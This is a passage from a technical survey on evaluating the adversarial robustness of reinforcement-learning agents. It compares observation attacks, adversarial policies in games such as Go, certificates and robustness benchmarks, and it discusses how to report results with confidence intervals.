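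In the same sweep, PA-AD used 935 of the 1,382 hours but gave the lowest return in only 3 of the 24 cases. SA-RL gave the lowest return in 8 cases. Robust SARSA did so in 13 with just 172 hours, and came within 5% of the lowest return in four more. But an evaluator who used only Robust SARSA would have missed some large failures. Under that attack, the RaC-Mono agent for Walker2d still had a return of 2,667, while PA-AD brought it down to 1,603.

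These results conflict with Sun and colleagues' comparison, in which PA-AD was the strongest attack on all eight agents from earlier robust training methods. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues' Robust SARSA figures for these agents match those in the SA-RL paper, which came from trying 30 settings, while Andam and colleagues tried 144. The agents also differed, and nobody has yet run both sets of attackers on the same ones. Until someone does, it makes sense to start with Robust SARSA because it takes little compute, and to use SA-RL and PA-AD before making any claim about the worst case.

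### Hostile opponents

When an agent plays against others, an attacker may not need to falsify the agent's observations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents against fixed victims in simulated sports between humanoid robots. As in SA-RL, the attacker treats the victim as part of the environment and learns by trial and error, without seeing the victim's weights. But it can affect the victim's observations only by moving its own body. The rules of the game limit the attack, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose a norm or an ε.

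The attackers needed less than 3% of the victims' training time. In a game where the victim has to run past a blocker, the trained blocker collapsed on the ground in an odd position instead of blocking, and the victim often fell over too. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the victim, the victim did much better against this attacker but worse against normal opponents. The odd posture evidently produced observations that the victim couldn't handle. Retraining the victim against this attacker helped, but a newly trained attacker found another weakness.

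Even very strong agents can be vulnerable to attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring before KataGo responds to the danger. People have learned to do this without a computer's help. An agent's rating against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor measure of its worst-case performance.

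KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defended programs withstood the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defences had covered particular examples of the weakness without removing it.

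An evaluation of a defended agent should therefore train new adversaries against that agent, just as an image defence should be tested with an adaptive attack. Replaying the old adversary tests only whether the defence learned its training examples. Go is also a favourable case for the defender because the rules are fixed, the program can search ahead, and self-play gives it practice against an opponent that is trying to win.

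### Searching over attack settings

Training thousands of attackers and keeping the best is a simple form of search. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, May 2026) uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. It attacks world-model agents, which learn to predict how the environment will respond and use those predictions to choose or learn their actions.

The search covers five kinds of attack, including both versions of APGD, FAB and Square, together with ε, the number of steps and restarts, and how to divide the effort between observations. It starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. A language model then proposes changes based on the results so far. WMAttack tries each proposal in a few episodes and tests the promising ones in more. It scores a setting by

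U = D + 0.25F − 0.15 log(1 + T) − 0.05V,

where F is the share of actions changed, T is the running time and V measures how much the returns vary. D is the loss of return divided by the size of the normal return plus one, so it exceeds 1 when the attack drives the return far enough below zero.

On 26 Atari games, WMAttack's average D was 1.034, compared with 0.446 for random search and 0.497 for a search modelled on *Claudini*. On 20 simulated control tasks, the averages were 0.682, 0.352 and 0.319 respectively. WMAttack's D of 7.146 on one game, PrivateEye, raises its Atari average a lot. Without that game, the three Atari averages are 0.79, 0.41 and 0.42, so WMAttack still has a clear lead.

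The reasons for the lead are less clear. WMAttack ran for 45% longer than random search on Atari and about twice as long on the control tasks. Its main reported average also comes from the best of six language models, and the other five gave averages between 0.715 and 0.916. In a separate test on Atari, removing both of WMAttack's main components lowered the average only from 0.665 to 0.615.

A more basic problem with using the search to measure robustness is that it sets its own perturbation budget. The best Atari settings use budgets between 8/255 and 26/255, and six exceed the stated maximum of 20/255. Like Canary's scores, the losses therefore aren't tied to any one budget. The score also subtracts running time, so the search can reject the most damaging attack. In the game UpNDown, one attack had a D of 0.890, but Guo and colleagues report a faster one with a D of 0.709.

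A D of zero also needs checking. In Freeway, WMAttack changed 52% of the agent's actions but had a D of 0.000, as did the other two searches. The agent probably scored nothing without an attack, so the attacks could not lower its score.

Evaluators could avoid these problems by fixing ε and the total computation, searching over the remaining settings, and scoring each combination by the agent's return alone. They could also add Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD to the search, since most of WMAttack's current options choose each perturbation without planning ahead.

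### Certificates for agents

Even a thorough search can't rule out a stronger attack. Certificates are meant to do that, and most certificates for agents start with bounds on the policy network's outputs. Interval bound propagation is the fastest way to compute these bounds. Convex relaxations usually give tighter ones because they enclose each ReLU unit between straight lines, which preserves information about how its output depends on the input. Both methods give lower and upper bounds on each action's score that hold under any permitted perturbation.

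If the lowest possible score of one action is above the highest possible score of every other action, no perturbation can change the agent's choice. Otherwise, several actions remain possible. An evaluator can follow every possible action at every step and find the sequence with the lowest total reward, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the absolute worst-case reward. This is a lower bound on the return if the agent and the environment are both deterministic. But with only two possible actions at each of 80 steps, there are 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴.

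They therefore propose the greedy worst-case reward, which follows a single sequence, taking at each step the possible action that the agent's network rates lowest. This runs quickly but isn't a certificate, because it is short-sighted in the same way as a per-step attack. In the example with three corridors, it would take the blocked one and give a reward of 7, although the true worst case is 0. On a short task in Freeway, the greedy result matched the full search at three budgets. At two others, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in the other three.

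The greedy result can still show how weak a certificate would be, because a full search over the same possible actions can never give a higher return than the greedy search. The next table compares the greedy result with a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

| Game and agent | No attack | Under PGD | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |
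| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 852 |
| Pong, undefended A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 |

SA-DQN, which adds a penalty for changed actions to DQN, seems almost unharmed by PGD in RoadRunner, but these bounds don't guarantee that it scores any points. The undefended Pong agent wins every point under PGD but may lose every point according to the bounds. The bounds could be loose, or PGD could be too weak. There is some evidence that PGD is too weak, because Sun and colleagues' PA-AD reduced a similar Pong agent's score from 20 to −13 with about an eighth of the budget, though that agent had been trained separately.

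The RADIAL agents do much better, which is expected because their training uses the same kind of bounds. Their greedy results still aren't guarantees. In RoadRunner, the greedy worst case is higher than the return without attack, and a lower bound on the worst case couldn't exceed that return except through random variation.

Using a proof in training doesn't certify the trained agent either. The RaC methods start from proven bounds on the loss of return, but for practical reasons they leave out some terms and estimate the largest reward from recent episodes. The RaC-Radial agent for Hopper was trained with a permitted loss of 20% but lost 43% under attack. Andam and colleagues also correct Zhang and colleagues' bound, which links the loss of return to changes in action probabilities. The correct factor, 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, is slightly larger, so the bound is even looser.

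Randomised smoothing avoids the need to bound the network's outputs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average the agent's action values over many noisy copies of each observation. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. With noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation of the observation with an ℓ2 size below

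R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the chosen action. If σ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, then R is about 0.13. This certifies one action, not the return. For the return, CROP either searches the tree of actions that it can't rule out, or adds noise throughout the episode and computes a lower bound on the average or a chosen percentile.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. It might seem that an evaluator could treat the whole episode as one long input and apply the result of Cohen and colleagues. But the attacker can see how the noise affected earlier steps and adapt to it, which the original proof doesn't allow for. Kumar and colleagues prove that a guarantee of the same form still holds. If the noisy agent reaches a given return with probability p, then under attack it does so with probability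 at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where ε is the ℓ2 size of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. Suppose an agent scores at least 15 in Pong in 90% of noisy episodes, with σ = 0.2. Against an attacker with a total budget of 0.2, it still does so in at least 61% of episodes.

This guarantee applies to the return, but its budget has to cover the entire episode. Changing every value in an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of 0.33. Doing so in 1,000 frames produces 0.33 × √1,000, or about 10.4, which is 52 times σ in this example. The guaranteed probability is then practically zero, even for an agent that keeps its full score under every attack tried at 1/255.

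## What current benchmarks for agents measure and where their scores mislead

Researchers can compare defences for image classifiers on RobustBench, but agents have no equally established leaderboard. The closest counterpart is *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark that runs the same attacks and defences on several agents. Three other benchmarks cover what it leaves out, such as camera images, errors in actions and rewards, and changes in the physics of a task.

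### How RoAd-RL works

RoAd-RL has four kinds of interchangeable module. A policy module contains the trained agent. An attack module changes each observation within a budget ε, and a defence module processes the result before the agent receives it. Metric modules turn the recorded episodes into scores. A researcher with a new defence only has to write that module to test it with all the existing agents and attacks.

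The metrics fall into four groups:

- Return metrics give the mean, the median and the relative loss of return.
- Risk metrics give the return in the worst episodes.
- Safety metrics count terminated episodes and violations specific to the task.
- Robustness metrics summarise how the return changes with ε, mainly by the area under the curve.

A LunarLander episode ends when the spacecraft crashes or lands safely, so an evaluator who uses termination rates has to record why each episode ended.

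The benchmark uses two tasks. In LunarLander the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, such as its position, speed and angle. In highway-v0 it drives among other cars using 25 readings. Mohan and colleagues trained six agents, one for each task with each of three common algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC). They then combined the six agents with four attack settings (none, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential readings) and eight defence settings (no defence or one of seven), for a total of 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 120 episodes at each of five budgets (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05), which makes 115,200 episodes.

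Only 69,120 of these episodes can involve a real attack, because a quarter of the configurations have no attack and the others are also run with an attack budget of zero. The published table also leaves out a third of the configurations, namely all 48 without an attack and the 18 that combine an attack with NormalizeClip, a defence that rescales and clips the readings.

### The area under the return curve

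The published results use a single score, the normalised area under the return curve:

score = area under the return curve with the attack / area under the return curve without it.

A score of 1 means the attack did no harm on average, and 0.5 means the agent lost half its return. With the usual trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, the budgets get weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, from smallest to largest, because they are unevenly spaced.

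The average can hide a sharp drop in performance at larger budgets. An agent that earns 100 points at every budget up to 0.025 and nothing at 0.05 scores 0.75, and so does one that earns 100 points without an attack and 74 at every other budget. The second agent is much safer if an attacker can reach 0.05, so the curve has to accompany the score.

### Results for attacks and defences

The next table shows some of the scores. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations, and feature squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels. Outlier clipping limits readings that differ sharply from the usual ones. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

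| Agent and attack | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.387 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
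| LunarLander, PPO, PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| Highway, PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Without a defence, the largest loss was for the SAC agent on LunarLander, whose score fell to 0.590 of its clean value under PGD. Temporal smoothing raised this to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss. Across the 18 combinations of agent and attack, smoothing raised the score in six, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in three, which doesn't support Mohan and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently performs well. The attacks had not harmed the SAC agent on the highway task, but smoothing nearly halved its score.

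Several defences did more damage than the attacks. With the detector, the DQN agent on LunarLander scored between −2.018 and −2.027 under all three attacks, so the harm almost certainly came from the detector. It plausibly flagged ordinary observations during fast manoeuvres and left the agent steering by old readings. The missing results for defences without an attack would settle whether the detector caused the harm. They would also show how much each defence reduces performance in normal use, as clean accuracy does for a classifier.

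Anyone repeating the experiment should check the software version, because the page for version 0.0.2 of the *RoAd-RL* library doesn't list the detector among its defences. The page instead lists a method based on principal components, which keeps only the main patterns of variation in the readings.

### Scores above 1 and far below 0

An agent can score above 1 even if it fails at some perturbation budgets. For example, attacks seem to help the PPO agent on LunarLander, which scores 1.428 under PGD, or 1.884 with added Gaussian noise. Mohan and colleagues rightly don't treat this as robustness. They explain that the agent is poorly trained and that small perturbations sometimes improve its return before larger ones make it collapse.

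Dividing by a small clean return exaggerates both gains and losses. With outlier clipping, the PPO agent scores as low as −16.7. The clean returns aren't published, so they can only be estimated roughly. If the SAC agent's clean return is close to its best average return in training, 286, its scores with outlier clipping and the detector correspond to about −240 and −180 points. If these defences bring the PPO agent down to similar returns, its clean return is only about 15 points, and its apparent gain of 43% under PGD is about 6 points. The PPO agent averaged 122.5 over its best 200 episodes in training.

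This is another reason to publish the returns themselves. Evaluators should also retrain or leave out an agent that hasn't learned the task.

### A score of exactly 1.000

The PPO agent on the highway scores 1.000 in all 21 cells of the table, with every attack and defence. Perfect robustness is unlikely to explain this, because even added noise and crude rounding leave the score unchanged to three decimal places.

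The agent may take the same action whatever it observes, like a classifier that gives every image the same label. In a driving task, a car that always slows down might avoid most crashes and score reasonably well. Another possibility is a fault in the code that passes the agent the original observation. A few checks can tell these apart:

- Record the size of the change in the observation that actually reaches the agent. If it is zero, the attack isn't connected.
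- Count how many actions change. If none do, replace the observations with random numbers. An agent that still behaves the same way is ignoring them.
- Raise ε far beyond any realistic value. An agent that uses its observations should eventually fail.

If the agent does ignore the traffic, the task is also questionable as a test, because a policy that doesn't look at the road would have beaten the DQN agent, which may look at it. The agent's best average return in training was 28.1, compared with 19.1 for the DQN agent.

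### Attacks that are too weak to compare agents

FGSM gave lower scores than PGD on four of the six undefended agents, although PGD is iterative and should normally beat a single-step attack. The gap was largest for PPO on LunarLander (1.282 against 1.428), and it was also clear for DQN on the same task (0.793 against 0.848). Mohan and colleagues take the DQN result as a sign that one gradient step is enough to cause errors, but the settings suggest another explanation.

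Their PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so a reading reaches the edge of its permitted range only if every step pushes it the same way. If seven steps push it up and three push it down, it ends up only 0.4ε from its original value. FGSM always moves each reading by the full ε. With steps of ε/4, as in the usual PGD attack on images, a reading could reach the edge even if some steps pushed it the other way.

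Both attacks maximise a loss at the current step, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a lower return for the agent. When PGD does less damage than the other attack, the evaluator can find out why by comparing the losses they reach on the same observations. If PGD reaches the lower loss, its search is too weak. If it reaches the higher loss, the loss is a poor guide to the return and the evaluator needs a different loss.

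The attack budgets also differ between agents. Attacks on DQN and PPO use an ℓ∞ limit, while those on SAC use ℓ2. On the highway, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.05 can change all 25 readings by 0.05, a Euclidean distance of 0.25, which is five times the limit for attacks on SAC. SAC's score of 1.002 under FGSM therefore doesn't show that it is more robust than DQN, which scores 0.969.

None of the attacks takes the defence into account, because in the library's code an attack receives only the observation, the policy and some settings. This matters even for simple smoothing. If an attacker changes a reading by +ε, −ε and +ε on three successive steps, the average moves by only ε/3. An attacker who knows about the averaging can use +ε each time and move the average by the full ε. The score of 0.752 for SAC with smoothing is therefore an upper bound, and possibly a loose one.

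### Tail risk as a robustness score

The library can also compute the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Suppose agent A earns 200 points in every episode, while agent B earns 240 in 90% of episodes and −160 in the other 10%. Both average 200. For α = 10%, the CVaR is 200 for A and −160 for B. For α = 20%, the worst 20% of B's episodes are half failures and half successes, so its CVaR is 40. Because CVaR can depend this much on α, a score reported without α is hard to interpret.

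CVaR also measures robustness to changes in transition probabilities. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) consider an adversary who multiplies each transition probability in a Markov decision process by some factor, where the product of these factors along any path may not exceed a budget η. They prove that the worst expected cost this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the original cost at α = 1/η.

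For agent B and α = 20%, η is 5, so the adversary can make failures five times as likely. Raising their probability from 10% to 50% changes the expected return to 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × (−160) = 40, which is the CVaR. The adversary has to divide this budget of 5 over the episode; for example, doubling the chance of one bad event and then multiplying the chance of the next by 2.5 uses it up. Chow and colleagues consider this limited adversary more realistic than a model in which the worst can happen at every step.

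The adversary can only multiply the probabilities of outcomes, so it can make existing risks more likely but can't add new ones. If the agent and the task are deterministic, every episode from a given start is the same, and the CVaR equals the ordinary return however easily a false observation could fool the agent. The CVaR of clean episodes therefore measures sensitivity to bad luck in the task, and an evaluator still has to attack the observations separately. The CVaR of attacked episodes is also useful, but it describes the worst episodes under one attack, and a stronger attack could make all of them worse.

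### Attacks on world-model agents

In RoAd-RL's published tests, agents act on short lists of readings. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) tests four agents that act on camera images, all from the Dreamer family of world-model agents. They compress each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that also carries memory from earlier steps. The policy uses this state to choose an action, and a second network, the critic, uses it to estimate the future return.

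The benchmark has ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, scored by success rate, and ten movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, scored out of 1,000. The attacks use FGSM and PGD with five losses. The last column shows in how many of the 80 combinations of agent and task each loss did the most damage.

| Loss | Aim of the changed image | Strongest in |
|---|---|---|
| Value suppression | Lower the critic's estimate of the return | 32 |
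| Policy entropy | Make the policy less certain of its action | 28 |
| Policy divergence | Move the action probabilities away from their normal values | 12 |
| Latent drift | Move the latent state away from its normal value | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | Make the state inferred from the image disagree with the predicted state | 4 |

Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that attacks on the latent state can be as damaging as attacks on the policy. This is true of some averages, but the two losses designed for world models were strongest in only 8 of the 80 cases. The success of value suppression is more surprising, because Dreamer's critic guides training but doesn't choose actions afterwards. The damage probably comes through the latent state, which the critic shares with the policy.

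The main score is again a normalised area, but the divisor is fixed at 1,000 points or a success rate of 1. This avoids RoAd-RL's problem with small clean returns, but it mixes robustness with normal performance. Without an attack, Dreamer-Pro averages 859 on the movement tasks and Dreamer averages 943, so Dreamer-Pro would score lower even if no attack had any effect.

The averages also make the agents look more robust than they are under the strongest attacks. R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, has a published average of 0.612 on the robot-arm tasks, which includes its score of 0.873 under random noise. Without the noise, its average is 0.560, and under the policy entropy attack alone it is 0.468. Even the 0.468 averages results from FGSM and PGD, and PGD takes the same ten small steps as in RoAd-RL.

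Some of the budgets are large, up to 0.12 and 0.16 in the tests of timing and transfer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.12 is about 31/255, nearly four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

### When the attack happens

ARB4WM varies the timing of attacks as well as their size. The table gives R2-Dreamer's average score on four movement tasks, where higher is more robust. These averages also include scores under random noise.

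| Observations attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.581 |
| First half of the episode | 0.749 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.808 |
| Every second one | 0.771 |
| Every fourth one | 0.937 |
| Every sixth one | 0.955 |

Early attacks did more harm than late ones, although both changed the same number of images. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the agent's memory. That may be right, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern. If an early attack knocks a walking robot over, the robot has to get up before it can earn more reward, whereas a late attack starts with the robot upright. To isolate the effect of memory, an evaluator could stop the attack halfway and replace the latent state with one computed from clean images of the same moments. Any improvement would be due to the memory.

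### Measuring how much a defence recovers

ARB4WM also tests input defences with adaptive attacks, which RoAd-RL does not do. The defences are JPEG compression, a median filter and Gaussian noise, and the attacker uses BPDA and EOT to get gradients through them. The score for each defence is its recovery:

recovery = (defended return − attacked return) / (clean return − attacked return).

If an attack lowers the return from 900 to 300 and a defence raises it to 600, the recovery is 0.5. If an adaptive attack then brings the defended return down to 400, the recovery is 0.17. The difference, 0.33, is the adaptive gap.

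JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most against ordinary attacks but lost much of this benefit against adaptive ones. Gaussian noise lost less, but only because it had recovered little to begin with. Preprocessing helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate and least when a cart had to balance a pole, possibly because filtering blurs the thin pole.

Recovery is misleading when the attack does no harm. For the SAC agent on the highway in RoAd-RL, the clean score is 1, the attacked score is 1.004 and the score with smoothing is 0.530. The formula gives a recovery of about 118, which suggests a very successful defence, but smoothing nearly halved the return. Evaluators should calculate recovery only where the attack causes a clear loss, and should also report the defence's effect on clean episodes.

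In a further test on one task, perturbations made on one agent also lowered the returns of the other three. ARB4WM doesn't cover changed physics or errors in the agent's actions.

### Noise in observations, rewards and actions

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of disturbances. It provides more than 60 tasks in robotics, safety and teamwork, and modules that disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. Users can combine several disturbances and choose how often each occurs, although not every task supports every type.

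The published experiments cover much less than the software does. Most of the "attacks" in them are Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.3, which is not targeted at an agent's weak points. In tests of PPO on HalfCheetah, returns fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the agent had trained without noise.

Many of the other experiments also apply the disturbance during training. They measure how well an algorithm learns in a noisy environment, not how well a trained agent copes with a new disturbance. PCRPO, an algorithm for safe control, did better with noise than without it, probably because the noise helped it learn.

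The only adversarial experiment uses a language model as the attacker. The model receives the current observation and the current and previous rewards, and returns a slightly altered observation. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, this attack lowered PPO's return more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did. This is weak evidence about the agent's worst case, because the prompt contains nothing about the agent's policy and the model doesn't search over alternative observations. The noise is also an unusual baseline, because it always raises the readings, by 0.5 on average.

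Gu and colleagues' software lets users plug in any algorithm as the adversary, so it could run much stronger tests than the published ones, which include neither a gradient attack nor an adversary trained against a finished agent.

### Changed physics

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which tests agents in simulations with different masses, friction and forces. The agent always sees the true state. For HalfCheetah, for example, the hardest setting varies the friction and the masses of the torso and one thigh. The evaluator divides each range into evenly spaced values, runs the agent with every combination, and reports the lowest and average returns.

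Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on five tasks, with ten training runs each. TD3 is ordinary training. Domain randomisation draws new physics for every episode, and M2TD3 trains the agent on the worst physics it can find. RARL trains the agent alongside an adversary that disturbs the dynamics, and NR-MDP gives an adversary control of part of each action. Scores are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

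| Training method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 scores highest in the worst case, and domain randomisation scores highest on average. RARL beats ordinary training in the worst case but does worse on average, so a user who expects mostly mild changes might be better off without it. The results vary greatly between training runs. Domain randomisation's worst-case score has a standard deviation of 1.16, more than twice the score itself, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that the differences between methods may be due to chance in many tasks.

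The scale also makes the scores hard to interpret, because one unit is the gap between TD3 and M2TD3, which differs from task to task. Suppose TD3 earns 2,000 points on one task, M2TD3 earns 2,100 and a third method earns 2,300. The third method scores 3. On another task, TD3 and the third method each earn 1,000 and M2TD3 earns 3,000, so the third method scores 0. Its average score is 1.5 and M2TD3's is 1, although M2TD3 earned 5,100 points in total and the third method only 3,300. The unit also differs between the two columns of the table, so 0.52 and 1.68 don't show that domain randomisation earns more on average than in the worst case.

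The ranges also affect the average. HalfCheetah's friction is normally 0.4 and is varied from 0.1 to 4, so more than 90% of the range lies above the normal value. Hopper's torso normally weighs 3.53, but the range stops at 3.0, so the normal robot isn't in the test set. An evaluator with a real machine in mind should base the ranges on measurements of it.

The suite can also run an agent against the adversary it trained with. In this test, NR-MDP scored 10,990 on HalfCheetah and RARL scored −74. But RARL did better than NR-MDP in the worst case on the same task when both were tested on the shared grid of physical settings. The two agents faced different adversaries in the first test, so Zouitine and colleagues advise against using it to rank the methods.

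### What the benchmarks cover

The table describes the published experiments. The software often allows more.

| Benchmark | What changes | Sizes tested | Strongest test | Adaptive tests of defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAd-RL | Sensor readings | ε up to 0.05 | Ten-step PGD | None |
| ARB4WM | Camera images | ε up to 0.16 | Ten-step PGD with five losses | BPDA and EOT against three defences |
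| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions and physics | Mostly noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 | A language model that alters observations | None |
| Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite | Mass and friction | Fixed ranges for up to three quantities | Lowest return on a grid | None; it tests training methods rather than input defences |

Robust-Gymnasium covers the widest range of disturbances but has some of the weakest attacks, so the number of disturbances in a benchmark is a poor guide to how hard it tests an agent. Schott and colleagues describe Robust-Gymnasium and the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite as young and less mature than the general robustness libraries.

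None of the four sets of experiments trains a new adversary against a finished agent. Andam and colleagues did so on a large scale, but few users of a general benchmark could spare the computing time. Adding gradient attacks on the critic would take much less. These attacks were the most damaging type in ARB4WM, but RoAd-RL doesn't include them. IRT SystemX's *Adaro-RL*, another library of attacks on agents, already has a single-step version.

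## Repeating, summarising and reporting the tests

Benchmark scores for agents come from a limited number of episodes and training runs, so some differences between scores may be due to chance. Robust accuracy has the same problem because evaluators measure it on a sample of images. This uncertainty is easier to calculate for a classifier because the choice of images is often the only source of chance.

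### Intervals for robust accuracy

If a classifier gets a share p of n attacked images right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting standard errors for tests of language models, and the same formulas apply to robust accuracy.

| Images | Standard error at 50% accuracy | 95% interval |
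|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point |

The confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from the choice of images, but not the error from using a weak attack. Thermometer encoding's accuracy fell from 50% to 0% under an adaptive attack, and no confidence interval around the 50% would have predicted that drop.

Two models tested on the same images need a paired comparison. Suppose model A gets 500 of 1,000 attacked images right and model B gets 520. If they had faced separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.58² + 1.58²) = 2.2 points, and B's lead would be 2 ± 4.4 points. On the same images, only those where the outcomes differ matter. The standard error is then

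√((d − Δ²) / n),

where d is the share of images that exactly one model gets right and Δ is the difference in accuracy. If B alone is right on 40 images and A alone on 20, d is 6% and the lead is 2 ± 1.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance. If the counts are 160 and 140, the lead is 2 ± 3.4 points.

The final gap between MeanSparse and the plain network on CIFAR-100 was 0.41 points on 10,000 images. By this formula, the gap is distinguishable from chance only if the two networks had different outcomes on fewer than about 440 images. Readers need the outcome for each image to check this, which is another reason to release those outcomes.

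An evaluator can also work out in advance how many images a test needs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates the number that gives an 80% chance of detecting a chosen gap. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 9,800 images if the models are tested on separate samples and their accuracies are near 50%. About 1,200 are enough if both models are tested on the same images and d is 6%.

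Comparing many models makes false positives more likely. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. *evalci* therefore adjusts its results for the number of pairs compared.

These formulas also assume that the images are independent. ImageNet-C contains 75 versions of each photograph, and a model that fails on one version will often fail on others. Treating the versions as separate photographs makes the interval too narrow. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error.

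### Episodes, training runs and adversaries

An agent's episodes form groups in the same way, because all the episodes of one trained agent share its weaknesses. If an evaluator trains R agents with the same method and runs each for E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between agents) / R + (variance between episodes) / (R · E).

With few agents, a 95% confidence interval for the mean return needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten.

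| Agents trained | Episodes for each | 95% interval for the method's average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | ±1,008 |
| 3 | 1,000 | ±994 |
| 10 | 20 | ±290 |
| 10 | 1,000 | ±286 |

Running fifty times as many episodes barely narrows the interval here, while training seven more agents cuts it by more than two thirds. More episodes do help if the claim is about one particular agent, because variation between training runs is then irrelevant.

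Worst-case results can vary more between training runs than averages do. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained the same robust method three times. Average success under attack was 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but success in the worst attacked condition was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

A few runs can also have similar scores by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores.

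Trained adversaries are a third source of variation, but averaging over them can hide the worst case, as it did in DEEPSEC. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested five agents against 432 PA-AD attackers each. The agent with the best mean and median over attackers failed catastrophically against some of them, while a lower-ranked agent never did.

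The same paper shows why evaluators have to repeat the search for attackers for each agent. For each of six defences, it identifies the most damaging 5% of the 432 attacker settings, about 22, and finds little overlap between the lists. An evaluator who tunes attackers on one agent and reuses the settings on another will probably overestimate the second agent's robustness.

Andam and colleagues also report the average return against the strongest few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, their own method beats SA-Reg if the average covers the strongest 2% or fewer, and loses if it covers more. Like average accuracy over several attacks, this average rises if the evaluator adds weak attackers. Adding them doesn't raise the lowest return, but that figure needs a correction for chance.

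### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

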